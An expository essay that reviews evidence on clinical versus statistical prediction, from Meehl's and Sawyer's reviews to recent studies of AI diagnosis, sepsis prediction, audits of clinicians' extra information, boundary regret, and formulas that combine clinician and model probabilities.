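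A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia had a more lopsided result. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how well patients would do, and set its weights by judgement. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. Grove and Meehl's figures work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatric staff across all 343 patients. The true gap may have been larger, because the staff's predictions had probably influenced the later ratings of patients' outcomes.

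In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. He asked how to combine information once somebody has gathered it. A formula can include a nurse's note or a psychiatrist's rating, so a win for the formula doesn't mean that tests are better than interviews. Meehl scored one study in favour of the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. In all the others, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

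### Sawyer's wider comparison

Most of these studies compared following a formula with ignoring it. They don't rule out that a clinician who sees the formula's answer might do better than both. Jack Sawyer looked at this possibility in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966). Sawyer thought that earlier reviewers had neglected the clinician's role in collecting information, so he crossed ways of collecting data with ways of combining them. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, lays out the resulting methods:

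| Data collected | Clinician combines the data | Formula combines the data |
|---|---|---|
| By a clinician, through interviews or observation | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Mechanically, through tests or records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both ways | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and, according to Pederson, found that a formula combined the data as well as or better than clinicians did, whether the data came from clinicians or from tests. Clinicians predicted less accurately from both kinds of data together than a formula did from the mechanically collected data alone. Clinicians who had a statistical prediction to weigh as advice also predicted less accurately than the mechanical composite, a formula that included clinicians' observations among its inputs. Clinicians still have an important job when the formula is followed,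 which is to supply those observations before the prediction is made.

The psychologist Robert Holt objected that some of the formulas in the review had never been tested on new cases, some of the people counted as clinicians were barely qualified to be called that, and some studies were too small to detect a difference. He also argued that a fair comparison would let clinicians make predictions for a first group of patients and study their hits and misses, since statisticians get to adjust a formula on a first group before the test. Campbell and colleagues replied that this would turn the clinical method into the statistical one. That reply seems hasty, because a clinician who has learned from feedback is still a clinician, and few clinicians get systematic feedback in practice.

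Pederson also points out that in the industrial comparisons, Sawyer's methods were tested on different groups of people, which is a problem for any ranking of strategies. The result for clinicians who saw a statistical prediction is therefore suggestive, and a firm conclusion would require testing the strategies on the same patients. Korman's 1968 review of forty attempts to predict managers' performance found no basis for assuming that formulas were superior.

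### The count of wins, ties and losses

William Grove and colleagues later did a much larger search for studies of health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. They found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons. They included only studies in which both methods made predictions about the same people and the formula had no information that the clinician lacked. In most of the studies, the clinician had more information than the formula.

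Grove and Meehl (1996) counted a study as a win for the formula or the clinicians if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, and as a tie if it was smaller. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were ties. The 8 had no obvious feature in common, such as a specialty or a type of patient, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information. The formulas kept their advantage even when the clinicians were more experienced. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

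Nearly half of the comparisons in the tally are therefore ties. Grove and Meehl would decide these in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But a formula and a clinician who tie may be wrong about different patients, in which case some way of using both might be more accurate than either alone.

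Grove and Meehl object to people who say that they "use both". If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still admit or reject the applicant. This is a good reply to someone who avoids saying what to do when the two disagree. It doesn't rule out combining the two predictions, because a school with two probabilities can average them and then decide.

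They have a better answer to the worry that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. Suppose a formula has been 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places. If it loses half of that advantage in a new clinic, it will still be more accurate than the staff there unless they are unusually good, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The clinic can also check by counting how often the formula is right and wrong over a few hundred cases. This check seems necessary for an AI tool, because the share of scans flagged in Aberdeen drifted even though the team had set the thresholds there.

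### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg gives some idea of where clinicians lose accuracy. Bishop and Trout describe it in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter of their 2005 book on epistemology. Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula for each psychologist, fitted to that person's judgements and not to the patients' true diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated.

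The formula's advantage probably comes partly from consistency. A psychologist gets tired or distracted and weighs the same score differently on different days, whereas the formula applies the psychologist's own policy every time. But in 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas whose weights were random except for their sign, which they set to match the direction in which each variable should count. These did about as well as formulas with the best-fitting weights, and better than the experts. For problems of this kind, choosing sensible variables and adding them up reliably seems to matter more than weighing them precisely, which experts tend to think they are good at.

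Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people who read a file and also held an unstructured interview made less accurate predictions than the file alone would have allowed. A clinician who overrides a formula because of an impression from a conversation could be making the same mistake.

### Broken legs and selective defection

Everyone in this debate accepts that formulas are sometimes wrong. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discuss a formula that successfully predicts whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should discard the prediction. A clinician can beat a formula by noticing rare facts like this one. In theory the formula could include such facts too, but there are endlessly many that might matter.

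Bishop and Trout accept the example but warn against using it to justify "selective defection", which means generally following a rule but overriding it in cases that look like exceptions. They argue that a rule more reliable than an expert is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so replacing its answers with the expert's reduces accuracy in the long run.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, that was true for a clinician who overrode the model always or at random, but not for one who overrode it with some skill. The warning therefore depends on evidence about how people choose when to override the model.

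Bishop and Trout cite three works, Goldberg (1968), Sawyer (1966) and Leli and Filskov (1984). Researchers gave people a statistical rule and let them override it, in some cases after telling them that the rule alone was more reliable than experts. People typically saw more exceptions to the rule ("broken legs") than there were, and they ended up less accurate than the rule. Expertise usually made no difference. Three works published between 1966 and 1984 are a thin basis for a general law, and Sawyer's is the review that Holt criticised. Still, they made the comparison that matters, between the results of overriding the rule and the results of following it.

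Bishop and Trout think overconfidence leads people to override models, and that poor feedback sustains it. An employer who hires after interviews sees how the chosen candidates turn out, but never sees the staff they would have hired from the files alone. Likewise, a clinician who overrides a model and treats a patient may never learn what would have happened if they had followed the model.

Bishop and Trout allow an exception for "grounded" rules, where a theory explains why the rule works, and this covers a good deal of medicine. Their example is a rule for estimating the extent of a prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a biopsy score and an MRI scan. Scientists understand why all of these except age are informative. An expert with a well-tested theory can sometimes improve on a grounded rule, particularly by using a fact that the rule leaves out. A radiologist has this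 sort of reason to override the rule if she knows that a shadow on the scan is a surgical scar, but not if she merely finds the scan unconvincing. Bishop and Trout expect even the good exceptions to be temporary, since somebody can add the missing fact to the rule.

The warning against overriding gets stronger as models improve. Suppose the clinician in the earlier example is still right for 800 of 1,000 patients, but a new model is right for 950. Suppose also that only the model is right for 170 patients, only the clinician for 20, and neither for 30. The break-even ratio, above which overriding helps, rises from 1.71 to 8.5. The skilled clinician from that example, overriding at the same rates as before, would now be right for 928 patients, 22 fewer than the model alone. With the old model, those overrides added 18 correct decisions. A sensible clinician would presumably override less often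 after learning how good the new model was, but even perfect overriding could add only 20 correct decisions.

### Point predictions and probabilities

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, objects that the older studies scored point predictions (single answers such as "this patient will relapse") rather than probabilities. A doctor who thinks a patient with chest pain has a 10% chance of a heart attack would predict "no heart attack" but still order tests. If the patient does have one, the prediction would be scored as an error, even though the doctor was right to order tests.

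This objection applies to Grove and colleagues' analysis, which scored predictions by hit rates and correlations. A correlation, like the area under the curve, does not measure calibration. The 64 wins therefore can't establish that following a formula gives better decisions at a threshold of 10%, though they don't suggest that clinicians would estimate probabilities better, either. In one experiment that Bishop and Trout describe, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was right were right only 73% of the time. The subjects were answering questions about causes of death, not diagnosing patients, so this is only a hint about how well clinicians estimate probabilities.

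There is a related difficulty in inferring the value of overriding from the accuracy of the model and the clinician separately. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider a planner who can impose treatment A on everyone, impose treatment B on everyone, or let people choose. Each treatment either succeeds or fails for each person. Let *C* be the success rate of A plus the success rate of B. If the planner knows only those two rates, then the success rate under free choice can lie anywhere between

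max(0, *C* − 1) and min(*C*, 1).

The same bounds apply when the two options are the model's answer and the clinician's. If the model is right 85% of the time and the clinician 80%, *C* is 1.65, and a clinician who chooses between the two answers could be right anywhere from 65% to 100% of the time. The full table for the 1,000 patients narrows the range to between 73% and 92%, so overriding the model could still help a lot or do serious harm. Even a large number of studies in which formulas outperformed unaided clinicians cannot settle which it does.

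Medical guidelines work partly as mandates, but clinicians often know things about a patient that the guidelines do not take into account. If clinicians used that knowledge perfectly, leaving them free to choose would be better than binding them. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that, because clinicians use it imperfectly, the right policy depends on how far they fall short, which policymakers rarely know.

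### AI alone against physicians with AI

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, is the most prominent recent version of the case. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five cognitive tasks: eliciting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They accept that humans will still be needed for physical procedures. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect AI to be good enough for some real workflows by 2030.

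Meehl's early comparisons were mostly between formulas and unaided clinicians. Emanuel and colleagues go further, arguing that a physician who checks a superior AI system is likely to make its results worse. Their evidence includes the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it. They also expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose some of their skill.

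epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, gives some of the other figures. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, and internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Even if the subset in the first comparison was harder than the rest, it would have to be very much harder to explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

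These differences are large, even though the models are old. Emanuel and colleagues point out that most of the studies they reviewed predate reasoning models, and that many researchers did not tailor the models to the task. They make an exception for radiology, where they think that AI has not reliably beaten physicians and that the two work best together. This exception matters because many of the careful comparisons of strategies come from breast screening and chest X-rays.

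The main weakness is that nearly all the data come from vignettes (written descriptions of cases) and simulated tasks. A vignette usually contains facts that somebody has already drawn out of the patient and judged worth writing down. In Sawyer's terms, it tests how well AI combines data that a clinician has collected, so a high score is good evidence for letting AI combine such data. It is much weaker evidence that AI would do well with a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom, and epocrates notes that the exchange of information between a model and its user is a known point of failure. Simulated consultations are closer to real ones, but an actor who has learned a case knows which facts belong to it, and a real patient may not.

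Another problem is that scoring treatment by whether it follows guidelines may favour the system that sticks to them, because a physician who departs from a guideline for a good reason would be scored as wrong. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's experience with quality improvement, and refers to the traditional distinction between the structure, process and outcomes of care. Prescribing the recommended drug is a measure of process.

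Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look at how the authors selected their evidence, though they don't make the figures wrong, since other researchers produced them. The authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable if the question is what current models can do, but it is a little inconsistent, because their own argument that physicians spoil good answers uses a result from GPT-4.

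### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

In October 2026, a peer-reviewed study further supported this position. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which uses AI to simulate a panel of clinical experts working through a case step by step. The system has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which is closer to practice than being given the whole file. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that its estimated testing costs were also lower, but describes only simulations on two sets of cases, with no real consultations.

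A system could raise its accuracy by ordering every available test, but MAI-DxO's lower cost suggests that its higher accuracy did not come from doing so.

The physicians may have been at a disadvantage, however. When Microsoft first announced results for the system in 2025, the physicians in the comparison had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. This restriction has some justification, since a physician who can search for a published case may find the answer. But a general physician with a baffling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, so the result probably overstates how much a hospital would gain by following the system instead of its usual process. The cases were also complex, whereas most patients have ordinary complaints. General physicians are right about those far more often, so they have less to gain from any model.

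## The case for leaving the decision to the clinician

The main argument for leaving the decision to the clinician is that clinicians know things about a patient that the model cannot take into account. In Meehl's standard example, a model predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg.

In an emergency department, a formula may normally be missing relevant facts, although people usually treat the broken-leg example as a story about exceptions because few cinema-goers have broken legs. A physician can see that a patient is grey and sweating, hear from his daughter that he is never this confused, and ask what tablets he takes. A formula that uses pulse, blood pressure and a few blood tests leaves out all of this. Even Lange's rule of deferring by default makes an exception for this kind of evidence.

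### First impressions of sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good test because treatment often has to start before most results are back. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 emergency physicians rated their suspicion of sepsis 15 minutes after each patient arrived, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study covered 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients and excluded those whose diagnosis was obvious. About 11% of the patients had sepsis as a discharge diagnosis.

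The physicians' ratings had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. A statistical model using only the data available at 15 minutes reached 0.84, and four standard screening scores reached 0.66 to 0.67. The results were similar with an hour's data.

The reference answer may have favoured the physicians, though. A physician who suspects sepsis at 15 minutes orders cultures, starts antibiotics and writes the suspicion in the notes, all of which could make a discharge diagnosis of sepsis more likely.

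A study in Basel had better protection against this. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked physicians how likely a bacterial infection was in 444 patients, before any blood results or scans were available. Where laboratory tests didn't settle the cause, experts decided it without seeing the physicians' ratings. The area under the curve was 0.87 for the physicians' first impression, 0.76 for C-reactive protein (a blood test for inflammation) and 0.65 for the National Early Warning Score, which adds up abnormal vital signs.

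Beating that score at telling bacterial from viral infections is not hard, because the score measures how ill someone is. The physicians had almost no advantage at predicting death within 30 days (0.84 against 0.83), a task that suits the score better. They were also far too pessimistic. Of the 82 patients they gave a more than 50% chance of dying in that time, 16 died.

The older scores are weak predictors by current standards, and so was the first sepsis model from Epic, a company that supplies hospital record systems. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model's alerts had a sensitivity of 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

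The second version of Epic's sepsis model is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. Depending on the health system, its correct predictions of sepsis came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

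But an order is only an indirect sign of suspicion, and Wong and colleagues did not ask physicians for their impressions. They also had to exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which the patient met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. A first impression is probably most useful for those patients. These studies don't show whether physicians at the bedside would still beat the new model on the same patients, and it would be unwise to assume that they would.

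### When ignoring the model is the most accurate strategy

Ignoring the model is better than following it if the clinician is right about more patients than the model is. But ignoring it is at least as good as every other strategy, including an ideal mix of the two, only if no output the model could give would justify changing the clinician's decision.

This can nearly happen with Epic's first model. It gave alerts for 14.7% of patients with sepsis and 4.7% of patients without it, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 3.1, and the absence of an alert multiplies them by about 0.9. If a physician treats for sepsis at a probability of 10% or more, an alert should change the decision only when the physician had put the probability between about 3.4% and 10%. The absence of an alert should change it only between 10% and about 11%. For all other patients, the physician can ignore the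 model without making a worse decision.

This calculation assumes that the alert is independent of what the physician already knows. In practice, both are based partly on the same vital signs, so an alert often adds little new information and the true ranges are probably narrower.

Ignoring a model can also be best when its output is useful but clinicians use it badly. Suppose a clinician is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and a model for 750. Only the clinician is right for 200 patients, and only the model is right for 50. As with overriding, the break-even point depends on a ratio, and seeing the output helps only if the clinician is more than four times as likely to switch to the model's answer when the model is right as when it is wrong. Perfect switching would add only 50 correct decisions, while indiscriminate switching would lose up to 150.

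### How to test whether clinicians know more than the model

A clinician can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome *Y* that depends on a recorded fact *X* and an unrecorded fact *U*:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

A good model predicts *X*, which is the best anyone can do from the record. The clinician sees both facts but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is above or below average, and is somewhat inconsistent:

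clinician's prediction = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise

The model can be much more accurate than this clinician, but only the clinician's prediction depends on *U*. A second clinician, who predicts sign(*X*) + noise, adds nothing to the model. Both clinicians are less accurate than the model, so an analyst who compares only accuracy could easily miss the difference between them.

Alur and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that among patients with the same model inputs, the clinician's decision is unrelated to the outcome. The test has five steps:

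1. Pair up patients whose model inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the clinicians' wrong decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the clinician made for the other. Then count the wrong decisions again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find how often the shuffled decisions contained fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties with another coin toss. This share is essentially the *p*-value.

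If clinicians use nothing beyond the model's inputs, the two patients in a pair are interchangeable, and swapping the decisions made for them does no harm on average. If swapping tends to make the decisions worse, the clinicians must have used other information to tell the patients apart. Most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap changes the number of errors only if the clinician made different decisions for the two patients and the patients had different outcomes.

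### The audit of bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The study compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and has nine inputs, including pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines allow hospitals to send home patients who score 0 or 1.

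An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as wrong if the patient died or came back and was admitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
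| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians look poor in the accuracy column mainly because they admitted almost everyone. That policy is reasonable if sending home someone who is bleeding is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. At the same sensitivity of 99%, the physicians had a slightly higher specificity than the score.

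Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2 and made no difference in the other 956. If the physicians had no information beyond those inputs, each of the 44 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split this lopsided in the physicians' favour would be less than one in ten billion. The *p*-value is reported only as below 0.001 because 1,000 shuffles can't produce a smaller one. The result doesn't depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless admission, since each of the 44 swaps would add one of each or remove one of each.

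The test does not show what the physicians knew. They may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and a hospital may have no record of it for someone who rarely sees a doctor, but a physician can ask the patient.

No algorithm could reproduce this information from the score's nine inputs alone, but a model with access to the medication list or the physician's notes might. As Bishop and Trout would expect, the result therefore reflects the limits of those inputs and doesn't show that clinicians have a permanent advantage over models in general.

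A more serious worry is that the physicians' decisions may have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to operate on than one at home, so some admitted patients may have had urgent procedures partly because they were there. The audit would count those admissions as good predictions. Alur and colleagues say that their method doesn't handle decisions that affect outcomes. They think the problem is much smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually chose whether to intervene, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. Those two facts probably remove most of the problem, but it could still affect some of the 42 pairs.

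### Finding the patients for whom the clinician helps

A hospital would also want to know which patients benefit from the physician's judgement. Grouping patients by the nine inputs does little to show this, because 2,893 of the bleeding patients fall into 669 groups, most with only a few people.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, use larger groups that they call indistinguishable subsets. The patients in a subset don't have to be identical, as long as no model in a chosen class can predict which of them will do badly. Formally, a subset *S* is indistinguishable if every model *f* in the class satisfies

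|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α*

The covariance measures how much the model's predictions and the outcomes vary together. When *α* is close to zero, every model's predictions are nearly useless for distinguishing patients within the subset, although they may have been essential for deciding who belongs in it. If the clinician's judgement still varies with the outcome there, the clinician is adding information that the predictions don't provide.

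The method then fits a simple formula in each subset that predicts the outcome from the clinician's judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that the formula's mean squared error is below that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus 2*α*. Suppose that half the patients in a subset do badly, and that a physician predicts trouble for 70% of them and 30% of the others. The covariance is 0.10, so the error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

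For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose the class of decision trees with at most three successive splits on the nine inputs or the score. They trained on the 2,893 patients, which produced seven subsets, and tested the method on the other 724. The physicians' decisions carried extra information in several subsets. But across all 724 patients, adding those decisions only reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant gain.

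That result seems inconclusive rather than negative. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.1278 to 0.1609 and 0.1211 to 0.1541), but both come from the same patients, so a paired comparison would have been more sensitive. The formula also included the physicians' judgement only as "admit" or "send home". When physicians admit 86% of patients, "admit" covers everything from mild concern to near certainty. Asking them for a probability might have helped more.

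The hospital can also use the subsets to set rules for when to admit everyone in a subset, send everyone home or let the physician decide. One such rule left only one subset to the physician and automated 86% of decisions. Compared with the physicians, it reduced needless admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of the patients who didn't need a bed, but sensitivity fell from 99.7% to 97.4%. If 42% of the 724 patients had a bad outcome, that means about 98 fewer needless admissions and 7 more missed cases. Guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so this rule would not be acceptable. It was also among the better-scoring of 2,187 possible rules tested on the same patients, so some of its apparent success may be luck.

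### Extra information without extra accuracy

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same idea to eight algorithms and three radiologists looking for collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung in the same 148 patients (29.6%), and the radiologists correctly identified some of these patients as not having one. Because the radiologists saw only the X-rays and did not meet the patients, their advantage came from reading the X-rays differently.

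The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. We can therefore count what would have happened if each radiologist's answer had replaced the algorithms'.

| | False alarms corrected | Collapsed lungs missed | Patients right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight algorithms | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

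Alur and colleagues measured performance by a correlation, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. All three radiologists beat all eight algorithms on that measure. But compared with calling every patient positive, two of the radiologists made only one more correct decision, and the third made nine fewer. The radiologists could tell these patients apart to some extent, but not well enough to clearly improve on calling everyone positive.

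### Boundary regret

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) generalize from this kind of gap. They argue that audits of extra information measure the wrong thing, because a clinician's information is worth having only if it changes what happens to the patient.

Their alternative is boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the model's preferred action after hearing from the clinician. Let *q* be the probability of disease given both the model's output and the clinician's judgement, and let *a* be the action that would be best on the model's output alone. Then

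boundary regret = *V*(*q*) − *R*(*a*, *q*)

where *R*(*a*, *q*) is the expected reward of action *a* when the probability is *q*, and *V*(*q*) is the expected reward of whichever action is best at *q*. Boundary regret is never negative. It is above zero only if the clinician's judgement moves the probability across a decision threshold.

Suppose the model's output is 30% and the choice is whether to treat. A correct decision earns 1 and an error earns 0, so the threshold for treating is 50% and the model's output favors not treating. The clinician then examines the patient. A third of the time the findings are worrying and the probability rises to 60%. Otherwise it falls to 15%.

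| Examination | Probability of disease | Reward for treating | Reward for not treating | Boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying (1 in 3) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reassuring (2 in 3) | 15% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |

The average boundary regret is 0.20 × ⅓, or about 0.067, so consulting the clinician adds about 67 correct decisions per 1,000 such patients. If treating a sick patient is worth 9 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 10%. The model's action is then to treat, and treating is still best at both 15% and 60%, so the clinician's information, though unchanged, no longer improves this decision.

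Shah and colleagues prove that average boundary regret always equals the value of consulting the clinician, provided that the probabilities are right. The probabilities after the examination average out to the original 30%, so sticking with the model's action has the same average benefit as it did before the examination. Any gain must therefore come from patients whose treatment changes. This is a version of an older result in decision theory, and it applies to any source of information. When that source is the model instead of the clinician, the result gives the condition under which a clinician can safely ignore the model.

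### The test on chest X-rays

To see whether the distinction matters with real readings, Shah and colleagues paired each of five radiologists with each of five conditions from the CheXpert test set, making 25 pairs. For each pair, the reference answer was the majority vote of the other four radiologists. The researchers estimated the boundary regret and how much the radiologist's answer improved the model's probability for each X-ray. They then calculated the correlation between these two quantities under three sets of rewards.

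| Decision threshold | Costlier error | Average correlation | Pairs with any boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Neither | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | Missed disease | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | False alarm | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the tenth of X-rays on which the model and the radiologist disagreed most. With a threshold of 5/6, even these disagreements almost never justified a different action.

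The figure of −0.112 is weak evidence that decision value falls as extra information rises, because it rests on only 7 pairs. In a check with 240 pairs, the three correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the link seems to fade at high thresholds rather than reverse. A threshold of 5/6 is also unusual in medicine, since it means doing nothing until the probability of disease reaches 83%. It might suit a dangerous operation, but not a decision to order another scan.

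The consequences are clearer when a hospital's radiologists have time to check only one X-ray in ten. With both kinds of error weighted equally, choosing the X-rays by expected boundary regret raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing by expected extra information raised it by 4.6 points, hardly more than the 3.9 points from choosing at random. With a threshold of 1/6, the extra-information score was again only slightly better than chance, although the radiologists' answers had plenty of value. This is good support for the objection, and it counts against using extra information to decide which cases clinicians should see, but not against consulting clinicians.

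However, the model in this test was poor. If checking a random tenth of the X-rays raised accuracy by 3.9 points, then about 39% of the checks, net of any that introduced an error, must have corrected one, so the model was wrong about at least that share of X-rays when all errors counted equally. Radiologists would improve a good model's accuracy much less. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with highly accurate classifiers of everyday pictures, about 96% of the strongest disagreements between people and classifiers had no boundary regret at a threshold of 1/2.

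Estimates of boundary regret can also be wrong near a threshold. In one simulation, multiplying or dividing the model's odds by about 2.7 made the estimate positive in half of the cases where the true value was zero. A hospital would need well-calibrated probabilities before relying on these estimates.

Even a correct estimate is only an upper limit on the gain from using the clinician's judgement, because it assumes that someone combines that judgement with the model's output perfectly. Audits can establish that clinicians have something to add, but not that overriding the model would add it, since that depends on how well they choose when to override. The second radiologist in the collapsed-lung example had information that the algorithms lacked, but would still have made the decisions worse by overriding them at every disagreement. Where the researchers did benefit from clinicians' extra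 information, they fed the clinicians' answers into a formula.

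## The case for combining the two judgements by a formula

A clinician who overrides a model has to guess which of the two is right about that patient. A mixing formula avoids this guess by combining the two judgements in the same way for every patient, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Sawyer's mechanical composite, which beat clinicians who were given a statistical prediction to consider, was a formula of this general kind.

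### Four formulas

In the earlier screening example, the radiologist puts a woman's probability of cancer, *h*, at 1%, and the model's output, *m*, is 9%. The service recalls anyone at 4% or above. Her combined probability depends a good deal on the formula.

| Formula | What it needs | Her probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average, (*h* + *m*)/2 | The two probabilities | 5.0% | Recall |
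| Weighted average, *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*, with *w* = ¼ | Also some idea of which source is more accurate | 7.0% | Recall |
| Equal average of log-odds | The two probabilities | 3.1% | No recall |
| Regression on both log-odds | Past patients with both judgements and a reference answer | 5.9% | Recall |

The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In an ordinary average, raising an estimate from 1% to 5% has the same effect as raising it from 51% to 55%. In a log-odds average, the first change has a much larger effect, because it multiplies the odds by about five, while the second raises them by about a sixth. The radiologist's very low estimate therefore has more influence on the log-odds average than on the ordinary one. This can be sensible for a rare disease, but a clinician's estimate of 0% would make the combined probability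 zero whatever the model's output, so an analyst has to limit estimates to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

The regression has the form

log-odds of disease = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *h*) + *c* × (log-odds of *m*)

and the analyst fits *a*, *b* and *c* to past patients. The 5.9% in the table comes from invented values of 1.38, 0.5 and 0.8. If *a* is 0 and the other two are ½, the regression is just the equal average of log-odds. If the clinician and the model have entirely separate evidence, *b* and *c* should both be 1, and *a* should be minus the log-odds of the disease in the population, so that the formula doesn't count the base rate twice. Suppose that 1% of the women attending have cancer. The radiologist's 1% then adds no evidence in either direction, and the combined probability is the model's 9%.

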